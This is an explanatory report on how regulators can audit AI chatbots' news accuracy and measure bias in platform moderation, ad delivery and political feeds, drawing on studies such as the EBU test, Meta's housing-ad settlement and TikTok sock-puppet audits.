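In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. The broadcasters used the free versions of the chatbots. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o, Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Copilot and Perplexity ran default models that users could not choose. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers.

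The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, mainly because 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems. The broadcasters had asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would add such a request, and it may have affected how the chatbots cited sources.

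The share of answers with a significant problem varied from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Each set contained only about 120 answers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The chatbots may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter. The EBU gave all the journalists the same definitions and examples, and editors checked every problem rated as significant, but the published method includes no measure of agreement between journalists. Four of the broadcasters worked in English, so their journalists could have rated the same batch of answers to show how much of the variation came from differences in their judgment.

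The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, so the chatbots were probably improving.

Error rates in tests from 2026 varied widely, partly because the tests counted different things. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The test included more than 3,100 questions, and the rate for election questions was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

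Marking an answer as wrong if it contains any error penalizes chatbots that write long answers. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five statements has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 statements has a 33% chance. Short answers, however, may leave out important context. Copilot did this most often in the EBU's test, and Sweden's public broadcaster thought this was because its answers were the shortest. A regulator should therefore publish errors per statement as well as per answer, and measure omissions separately.

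Forum AI also used AI judges, calibrated against human experts, to rate large numbers of answers. A regulator could do this too, but it would need to publish how often the AI judges and the experts agreed, as it would for two human reviewers.

The seriousness of an error also matters. In October 2026, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting in the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

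The choice of questions can also affect the results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims that are already spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The figure was 35% in August 2025, but that round covered only ten chatbots (NewsGuard, 2025). In August 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A regulator that tested only the chatbot Gemini could therefore miss problems in Google's search summaries.

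Most of these tests measure correctness at one moment. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also measured consistency and stability by asking several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of those questions. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and in a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

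Daily testing also helps when models change. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. NewsGuard's January 2026 list specifies ChatGPT-5.2 but gives only product names for most of the others, and a name such as "Claude" can refer to several models with different error rates. A regulator should record the exact version, settings and date of every answer, and put the same questions to the old and new models during the changeover. It could then tell whether a lower error rate came from a better model or from easier questions.

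## Measuring bias

Bias on a platform can take several forms. A moderation classifier may make more mistakes about one group's posts than another's. An advertising system may show a job ad mostly to men, or a feed may show one party's politicians more prominently than their rivals. An auditor has to compare different things in each case. Finding a gap alone does not establish why it arose or whether anyone intended it.

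| Form of bias | What the auditor compares | Baseline | What a gap leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | Wrong decisions about each group's posts | Independent reviewers' verdicts | Whether the cause is the model, its threshold, user complaints or harder posts |
| Unequal delivery | Who sees an item, such as a job advertisement | The audience the advertiser chose, or a second advertisement with the same audience | Whether the cause is users' clicks, rival bids or the platform's assumptions |
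| Unequal treatment of viewpoints | How prominently each side's posts appear, or how often the platform removes them | Disputed | Whether the system responds to the viewpoint or to the style of the posts |

### Unequal error rates

Suppose reviewers identify 10,000 lawful posts in English and 10,000 in Bulgarian, and the platform's logs show that its classifier removed 90 of the English posts and 180 of the Bulgarian ones. The false-positive rates are 0.9% and 1.8%, so the gap is 0.9 percentage points. If p is the error rate in each language and n the number of posts, the 95% confidence interval is:

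gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

This gives a range of about 0.6 to 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 1,000 posts in each language, and 9 and 18 of them removed, the range would be −0.1 to 1.9 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment.

The formula assumes that the posts are independent. If 60 of the 180 Bulgarian removals came from one news site whose name resembles a slur, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the auditor should limit how many posts each account contributes.

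Even a clear gap has several possible causes. The company may have trained the classifier on little Bulgarian text or set a lower removal threshold for Bulgarian posts. To check whether the Bulgarian posts were harder to judge, the auditor could have each post translated into the other language and run both versions through the classifier. If the gap remains, differences in content do not explain it. Half the posts should originate in each language, because translation can change a post's tone.

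The gap also does not show that anyone wanted to silence Bulgarians, since the engineers may have tested the software mostly in English. Under EU equality law, however, a neutral-looking practice can be indirect discrimination, whatever the company intended, if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Equal error rates do not make a classifier equal in every other respect. Suppose it has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for two groups, but 2% of group A's posts break the rule and 10% of group B's do. Out of 10,000 posts from group A, it removes 140 violations and 98 lawful posts. Out of 10,000 from group B, it removes 700 violations and 90 lawful posts. Napolitano describes four common measures of fairness, and this classifier satisfies only two of them:

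| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all posts removed | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Equal opportunity | Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 59% | 89% |

Of the posts the platform removes from group A, 41% are lawful, compared with 11% for group B. A campaigner could accurately cite these figures and call the difference discrimination, and the company could answer, also accurately, that it removes lawful posts from both groups at the same rate.

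Retraining would not settle the argument, because the measures depend on one another:

false-positive rate = recall × [violation rate ÷ (1 − violation rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

To raise group A's precision to 89% with the same recall, the company would have to cut group A's wrongful removals from 98 to 18. Group A's false-positive rate would then be 0.18%, less than a fifth of group B's. As long as the groups' violation rates differ and the classifier makes some wrongful removals, the company cannot equalise recall, precision and the false-positive rate between them at once. According to Napolitano, the draft European standard on bias acknowledges that companies cannot optimise every measure together.

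An auditor therefore has to say which measure fits the law's aim. If the aim is to protect free expression, the false-positive rate fits best, because equal rates across groups give people who obey the rule the same risk of losing a post. If the aim is to protect people from hate speech, recall matters more, but the auditor should group posts by whom they attack instead of who wrote them. Demographic parity makes little sense for moderation, since the platform could achieve it by deleting more lawful posts from group A. It makes more sense for job advertisements, where both groups have a claim to hear about the vacancy.

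The DSA mentions non-discrimination but does not specify which of these measures to use, so the regulator would have to justify its choice when it publishes the criterion. The regulator should also examine the rule itself. If the rule forbids a slur that group B's members use jokingly about themselves, the 10% violation rate is partly a product of the rule. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to also count the burdens that follow an error. Two groups with the same false-positive rate are treated unequally if one waits two days for an appeal result and the other waits two weeks.

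### Advertisements for jobs and housing on Facebook

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an early experiment on online advertising in which researchers simulated male and female users. Google showed the simulated men more advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or other users had caused the difference. Advertisers were a plausible cause, since the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let them exclude users by race.

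Researchers have used paired-advertisement experiments to separate the effect of rival advertisers' bids from the platform's response to an advertisement's content. They buy two job advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and change only the job on offer. If rival advertisers bid more for women's attention, both advertisements should reach more men. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the difference must come from the platform's response to the content.

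The first large experiment of this kind, in 2019, found strong skews on Facebook. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Facebook showed lumber industry vacancies mainly to white men, vacancies for taxi drivers and janitors mostly to Black users, and those for supermarket cashiers disproportionately to women, though the researchers had not asked for this. The experiment could not show how much of the skew came from users' clicks and how much from what Facebook's model had already learned. If an employer objects that the groups differ in their qualifications, an auditor can respond by pairing two jobs that need the same skills, such as delivering pizzas and delivering groceries.

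In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case within a week. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest the Fair Housing Act allowed. It also gave up a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and promised to build a system to even out ad delivery. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

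Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the "eligible audience", meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's services in the past 30 days. For sex, and separately for estimated race, the measure is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience's impressions − group's share of this advertisement's impressions|

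An impression is one showing of an advertisement. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but 40% of the advertisement's, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the advertisement's impressions from men to women to match the baseline. The system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's automated bids.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10% and the share with a variance of at most 5%, and raised these targets in stages. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, first checked the results in June 2023. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. The figures below are for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

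| | Target, first review | Result | Target, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta was judged against a precise criterion that it had negotiated with a public authority, which most DSA audits lack, and it met every target. The evidence for this was weaker, partly because Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data, which could reveal errors in the arithmetic but not in the totals.

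### Testing Meta's remedy from outside

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three gaps in the criterion. One is that it counts impressions instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Another is that it allows "levelling down", in which a platform removes a disparity by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favored group without reaching anyone new in the other.

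Meta's target also gives a small advertisement the same weight as a large one. In a study of 32,867 political advertisements, used as a stand-in for housing ones, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet its 81% target for race while leaving the largest advertisements, and so most impressions, as skewed as before. The study did not show that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that passed and failed.

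To test the system, they then ran each of six advertisements twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The advertisements were for products such as golf, hair care and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

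The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected advertisements. This almost guarantees that the corrected advertisements will look close to the baseline. But the researchers also estimated the baseline from the number of people on their lists whom Meta matched to accounts and got nearly the same result, so the improvement is probably real.

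Across 36 pairs, Meta's system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. Splitting the budget equally between groups and running a separate campaign for each reached more people for the same money, so the loss resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

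Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as housing, Black users received about 43–44% of the impressions. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any correction. This test used only one advertisement, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that the system also ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits, so it could balance delivery between men and women, and between Black and white users, while still reaching too few Black women.

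### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, the evidence came from Global Witness. Its method is described in an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and paid Facebook to show them for about a week. According to KVIA, a US television station, the group found similar skews in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa.

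In France, women made up 93% of the audience for the preschool job advertisement and 6% of the audience for the mechanic job advertisement. The mix of Facebook's users cannot explain a gap that large. Even if 60% of users were women, the preschool audience would be far above that baseline and the mechanic audience far below it.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the Dutch complaint on 18 February 2025. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the decision as Opinion 2025-17 and the finding as indirect discrimination based on gender. The Institute held that the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it. This approach is useful for regulators because an outsider with a small advertising budget can establish the skew, and the company, which holds the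 logs and the model, then has to explain it.

Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw certain advertisements more than others, but according to Bannor, the Institute found no age discrimination. She also says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, age, location and interests to decide who sees an advertisement. Meta disputed that Dutch authorities had jurisdiction over it.

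France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the Defender recommended measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to respond.

Meta compared its system to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison explains why a skew can be profitable. However, a woman can pick up a sports magazine and read its advertisements, but if Facebook never shows her a mechanic's job, she does not know that she has missed it. Past clicks are also poor evidence of interest if the system rarely gave women the chance to click.

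### What has happened since

Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the French decision in November 2025. Neither the Dutch nor the French body can fine a company, so the rulings depend on Meta's cooperation or on further legal action. Anadolu Ajansı's report, published a year after the French decision, mentions limits on how advertisers may target job advertisements in the EU, but no change to how Meta delivers them. Limits on targeting would not remove the skew, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex.

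Court oversight of Meta's housing settlement was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to prove to an outside reviewer that it meets the targets.

A private civil rights group, the Equal Rights Center, also sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. According to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, the suit alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public non-profit colleges disproportionately to white users. A judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the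 most important tech case* stresses that the suit challenges only how Meta delivers ads, not how advertisers target them, and that it relies on local civil rights and consumer law. If the case goes to trial, Meta may have to disclose internal evidence that Guidehouse never saw.

### The baseline problem in political bias

The two advertisements in a pair share an audience, which gives auditors a natural baseline, but political posts have none, so the measured bias depends on the baseline auditors choose. Suppose a right-wing party's politicians have 60% of the two main parties' followers on a platform and a left-wing party's have 40%, and the ranked feed gives the right-wing party 55% of the two parties' impressions. The feed favors the right by five points compared with equal exposure, but favors the left by five points compared with exposure in proportion to followers. If a chronological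 feed would also give the right-wing party 55%, because its politicians post less often, the ranking has no overall effect on either party's share.

Each baseline reflects a view of what a feed is for. Equal exposure gives each party the same visibility, as in a televised debate, but somebody has to decide which parties to include. Exposure in proportion to following reflects users' choices, but the platform may have suggested the accounts they follow. A chronological feed is easy to define, but it favors politicians who post frequently. An auditor can report results for all three baselines, but should choose one as the audit criterion before seeing the data. There is a separate dispute over whether a public authority should make that choice at all.

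*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared how far the same politicians' posts spread with and without Twitter's personalization algorithm. The baseline was a randomly chosen control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed without personalization. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also favored right-leaning news sources in the United States.

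This evidence is strong, but the system it describes no longer exists. It shows that the ranking caused the difference, because accounts were assigned to the control group at random, but not that the ranking responded to ideology. A model that ranks posts higher for attracting replies would amplify whichever side provoked more of them, even if it had no information about politics.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a smaller study, recorded the posts that loaded in volunteers' browsers for a week, then randomly restricted each volunteer to the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but that news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less likely to match the user's own politics. Both studies' findings can be true, because a feed can amplify right-wing politicians and still show each user less news from their own side.

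The newest randomised evidence on X is about how the feed affects users' beliefs. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected partisanship or hostility between the two sides' supporters.

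A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who returned to the chronological feed kept following the conservative activist accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. If an auditor compares the two feeds on long-standing accounts, the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's past influence, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's effect. Testing new accounts as well, or recording which follows began with a recommendation, would help auditors separate out this past influence.

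The experiment took place in 2023, so it did not test the Grok-based recommender that X uses now. A shift in opinion also does not show whether a feed treats viewpoints equally, because a feed that showed viewpoints in strict proportion could still change people's opinions if one side's posts were more persuasive.

Comparing whole feeds can hide the effect of particular content. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. After a week, participants' feelings towards the other side had changed as much as they normally would in about three years. The researchers measured this the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded since. An auditor who wants to know how a ranking rule affects political hostility should change that rule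 alone instead of switching off the whole algorithm.

Auditors can use the paired-advertisement method to test moderation. They can write 500 posts that insult the supporters of one party, make a copy of each with the other party's name, and run both sets through the classifier. If it removes 60 of one set and 20 of the other, it treats the same words differently depending on their target. Counting real removals would be a weaker test, because one party's supporters may break the rules more often.

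### Missing data on race, religion and politics

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them. Users tell Facebook their sex, and Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown by sex, which is one reason the proven European cases concern gender. Bannor suspects that ethnic origin and religion also affect delivery, but the Global Witness tests could detect differences only by sex and age. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, so a regulator would need a clear legal basis to collect it.

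According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database does not record race. Meta therefore estimates it from surnames and US postal areas. For each race, the method multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the area. It then scales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the area. The products are then in the ratio of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated chance that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or two-thirds.

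Meta assigns a person a race when their surname and area suggest at least a 50% chance that it is correct. If two-thirds of the people with a given surname in an area are Black and a third are white, all of them would count as Black. With a threshold of 70%, none of them would. Guidehouse found that the choice of threshold changed the results in its artificial data, but it accepted 50% as standard practice.

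Such mistakes usually make bias look smaller. Suppose an advertisement reaches 30% of one group and 20% of another, but a fifth of the people whom the auditor places in each group belong to the other. The auditor would measure 28% and 22%, a gap of six points instead of ten:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share wrongly placed in the first group − share wrongly placed in the second)

An auditor who knows the two shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, and must divide the margin of error by 0.6 as well. This correction works only if the misclassified people behave like the rest of their true group. That may not hold when auditors estimate race from addresses, because Black people in mostly white areas may use the platform differently from those in mostly Black areas.

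Imana and colleagues avoided guessing voters' race by using North Carolina's public voter records, which record it. They uploaded lists with only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, and inferred the racial split from Meta's regional figures. Regions can differ in other ways, so earlier studies repeated the test with the regions reversed. Electoral rolls in Europe generally do not record race, so a European regulator could not copy the method directly.

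A regulator could survey users about their religion or political views, with their consent, and have an intermediary link the answers to the platform's logs and return only totals. But a random sample of 5,000 users would include only about 100 members of a religion to which 2% of users belong, so the survey would have to recruit more of them. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

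Protecting privacy can add further error. Meta adds random noise to its counts by race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. An error of 20 people hardly matters in a group of 5,000, but it can badly distort the result in a group of 50. Imana and colleagues warn that a company could also blame such noise for any discrepancy an outside auditor finds.

Auditors measuring political bias often find it easier to classify the speakers than the audience. The 2021 Twitter study measured the reach of elected politicians, whose party is public, so it required no guesses about how anyone voted. The same approach would not reveal whether a platform wrongly removes more posts by ordinary conservatives than by ordinary liberals. To find that out, an auditor would have to ask users about their politics, or infer their politics from the accounts they follow and test the inference on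 people who have stated their views.

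## Testing a platform from the outside

A regulator can learn a lot about a platform before the company hands over any logs. It can collect public posts, ask users what they see, or open accounts and record what the platform shows them. The table covers six methods, most of which appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide for regulators.

| Method | Question it can answer | Typical error | Main cost |
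|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages | What does the platform show everyone? | Misses personalised content | Repairing the software when the site changes |
| Official data interfaces | What are people posting about a topic? | Missing posts | Applications, and limits on requests |
| User surveys | What do users notice? | Faulty memory | Recruiting respondents |
| Data donation | What did these users see or watch over several months? | Unusual volunteers, incomplete records | Payments and data protection |
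| Sock-puppet accounts | Does the platform treat two kinds of user differently? | Unrealistic behavior | Devices, servers and constant supervision |
| Browser tools | What do volunteers see, and how would a different feed affect them? | Leaves out phone apps | Software, and keeping volunteers for months |

### Public pages and official data

An auditor scrapes a page with software that opens it at set intervals and saves the items and their order. This works best when every visitor sees the same page. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), researchers queried Reddit's r/popular, a feed of trending posts, for 11 months without test accounts. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a trending list drops one party's posts sooner than its rivals' posts with similar votes. Scraping cannot show how many people saw each post, and a small change in a site's layout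 can break the software.

Several platforms also offer interfaces through which approved researchers can search public posts. The auditor applies for access, writes a query and downloads the results, but the company decides which posts count as public. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested two of these interfaces. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to their test accounts, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the interfaces. They retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

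The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. Deleted posts are a more lasting problem. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked their TikTok sample in March 2025, 79% of the non-political posts were still online, but only 54% of the political ones. An auditor who relied on the interface would undercount election falsehoods that TikTok removed after many people had seen them. Neither interface covers live streams, and Meta allows only 1,000 queries a week.

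### Surveys and donated data

A survey is the simplest way to find out what users notice. The auditor draws a sample, asks everyone the same questions and adjusts the results to match the population. But people forget most of what they scroll past, and they cannot report what a feed left out.

Data donation lets an auditor use a platform's records instead of relying on users' memory. EU data protection law entitles users to a copy of the data a platform holds about them. The user requests this file, removes anything private and uploads the rest to the auditor's website. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) describes such a project for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The researchers paid users $5 for the required data and $1 for each extra category, such as search history, and did not collect private messages. They also ran their own accounts, logged all activity on them and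 compared the logs with the files the platforms supplied. A regulator should make the same comparison, because a platform's file may be incomplete.

Donated data can understate the exposure a regulator most wants to measure, because a teenager who has watched hundreds of videos about self-harm may not want to share the record. Donations also leave gaps because, as Weatherall, Angus and Carah (2026) point out in *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’*, knowing why one person received an advertisement reveals little about who did not receive it. They want Australians to have stronger rights to download and donate their data, and researchers to have protection from retaliation by platforms.

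### Building sock-puppet accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor runs accounts that differ in one respect and compares what the platform shows them. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether TikTok's "For You" feed treated accounts interested in Democratic content the same as accounts interested in Republican content.

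The auditor first writes a persona, which sets the account's stated age, sex and location, its interests, and how it reacts to content. Data donated by users can make this behavior more realistic. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study in which 347 TikTok users donated records showing how often they liked videos and how much of each one they watched.

A new account has no viewing history, so the auditor has to create one. Ibrahim and colleagues had each partisan account spend a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. The account then scrolled through the "For You" feed for six days, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid TikTok's bot detection. The team matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes, so that neither group of accounts watched more popular material. But the team's paper, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election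 of Our Lives*, reports that the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. Some of the difference between the two groups' feeds may therefore reflect the type of channel rather than the party.

The choice of warm-up action matters too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok and found that watching a video for longer affected recommendations more than following its creator, the opposite of what the original tests had found more than three years before. Mosnar and colleagues also requested the data TikTok held on their test accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used TikTok's website instead of its app. Liking videos on the website may therefore have no effect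 on an account's recommendations, and requesting the account's data is an inexpensive way for an auditor to check whether the likes were recorded.

Auditors have to hold location and device constant, or either could explain any difference they find. Ibrahim and colleagues used identical Samsung phones, which they reset to factory settings every week. They gave each phone a false GPS position in New York, Texas or Georgia and routed its traffic through their own servers rather than a commercial service, which TikTok might have recognised. Mosnar and colleagues rented servers and found that some were not in the country the provider had stated. This mismatch may be why TikTok banned 20 of their accounts during or after the test. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the test.

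Control accounts show how much feeds differ by chance. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, and the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only about 10%. Comparing one Democratic account with one Republican account would therefore be almost worthless. Ibrahim and colleagues ran three accounts for each party in each state every week. They also ran three neutral accounts in Georgia, without a warm-up, to see what TikTok recommended to users who had shown no interest in politics.

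Finally, someone has to label the content the accounts saw. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that three language models processed the video transcripts and voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. The researchers checked this procedure against human judgments. But only 23% of the videos had transcripts, and a transcript omits pictures and tone of voice. A sample of the videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix, so the missing transcripts are less likely to have greatly distorted the results.

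### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose a regulator suspects that 7% of the videos an app recommends to teenage fitness fans promote extreme dieting, compared with 5% for teenage music fans. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level. If every video were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

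The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 5% and 7%, n is 2,207, so about 2,200 videos per group would be enough.

But videos shown to the same account are not independent, because one dieting video that holds the account's attention makes another more likely. The auditor has to multiply n by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation within accounts

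With 100 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 13,100 videos, or 132 accounts. If the correlation were 0.1, each group would need 241 accounts, so the regulator should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

Longer sessions do little to reduce the number of accounts needed. If each account watched 1,000 videos instead of 100, the regulator would still need 113 accounts per group, and no amount of viewing would reduce the number below 111. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore run many accounts briefly, provided each one watches enough for the recommender to learn its interests.

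The regulator should also expect to lose accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs but could use only 323, after bans, internet failures and a stretch in summer when their Texas phones went offline and nobody was available to fix them. At that rate, the regulator would have to start with 232 accounts per group to finish with 132. With 21 phones and one run per phone each week, as in the TikTok study, testing both groups would take about 22 weeks. The app would probably change in that time, so the regulator should run accounts from both groups every week.

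### What TikTok recommended before the 2024 election

Between late April and early November 2024, the test accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. The team reported that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on the Republican accounts.

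The researchers tested whether greater popularity could explain the skew toward Republican videos. They calculated the skew they would expect if TikTok chose videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, followers or similar measures. None of the 48 versions they tried produced a skew as large as the one they observed, and most would have favored Democratic content.

However, none of the 48 versions included how long people watched each video, which outsiders cannot see and which Mosnar and colleagues found to be the strongest influence on recommendations. In the earlier version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that a hidden measure would have to favor Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares together, and argued that this was unlikely. But those four measures explained only 5.7% of the skew, which suggests that the Republican lead on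 them was small, so a lead several times as large in watch time is plausible.

The study is therefore good evidence of unequal exposure but weaker evidence of unfair treatment. A regulator whose criterion required equal exposure for both parties could use the result as it stands. If the criterion allowed differences that reflect users' interest, the regulator would need TikTok's data on watch time.

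The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they saw content favorable to their own side. This fits the test results, although neither group could compare its feed with the other's.

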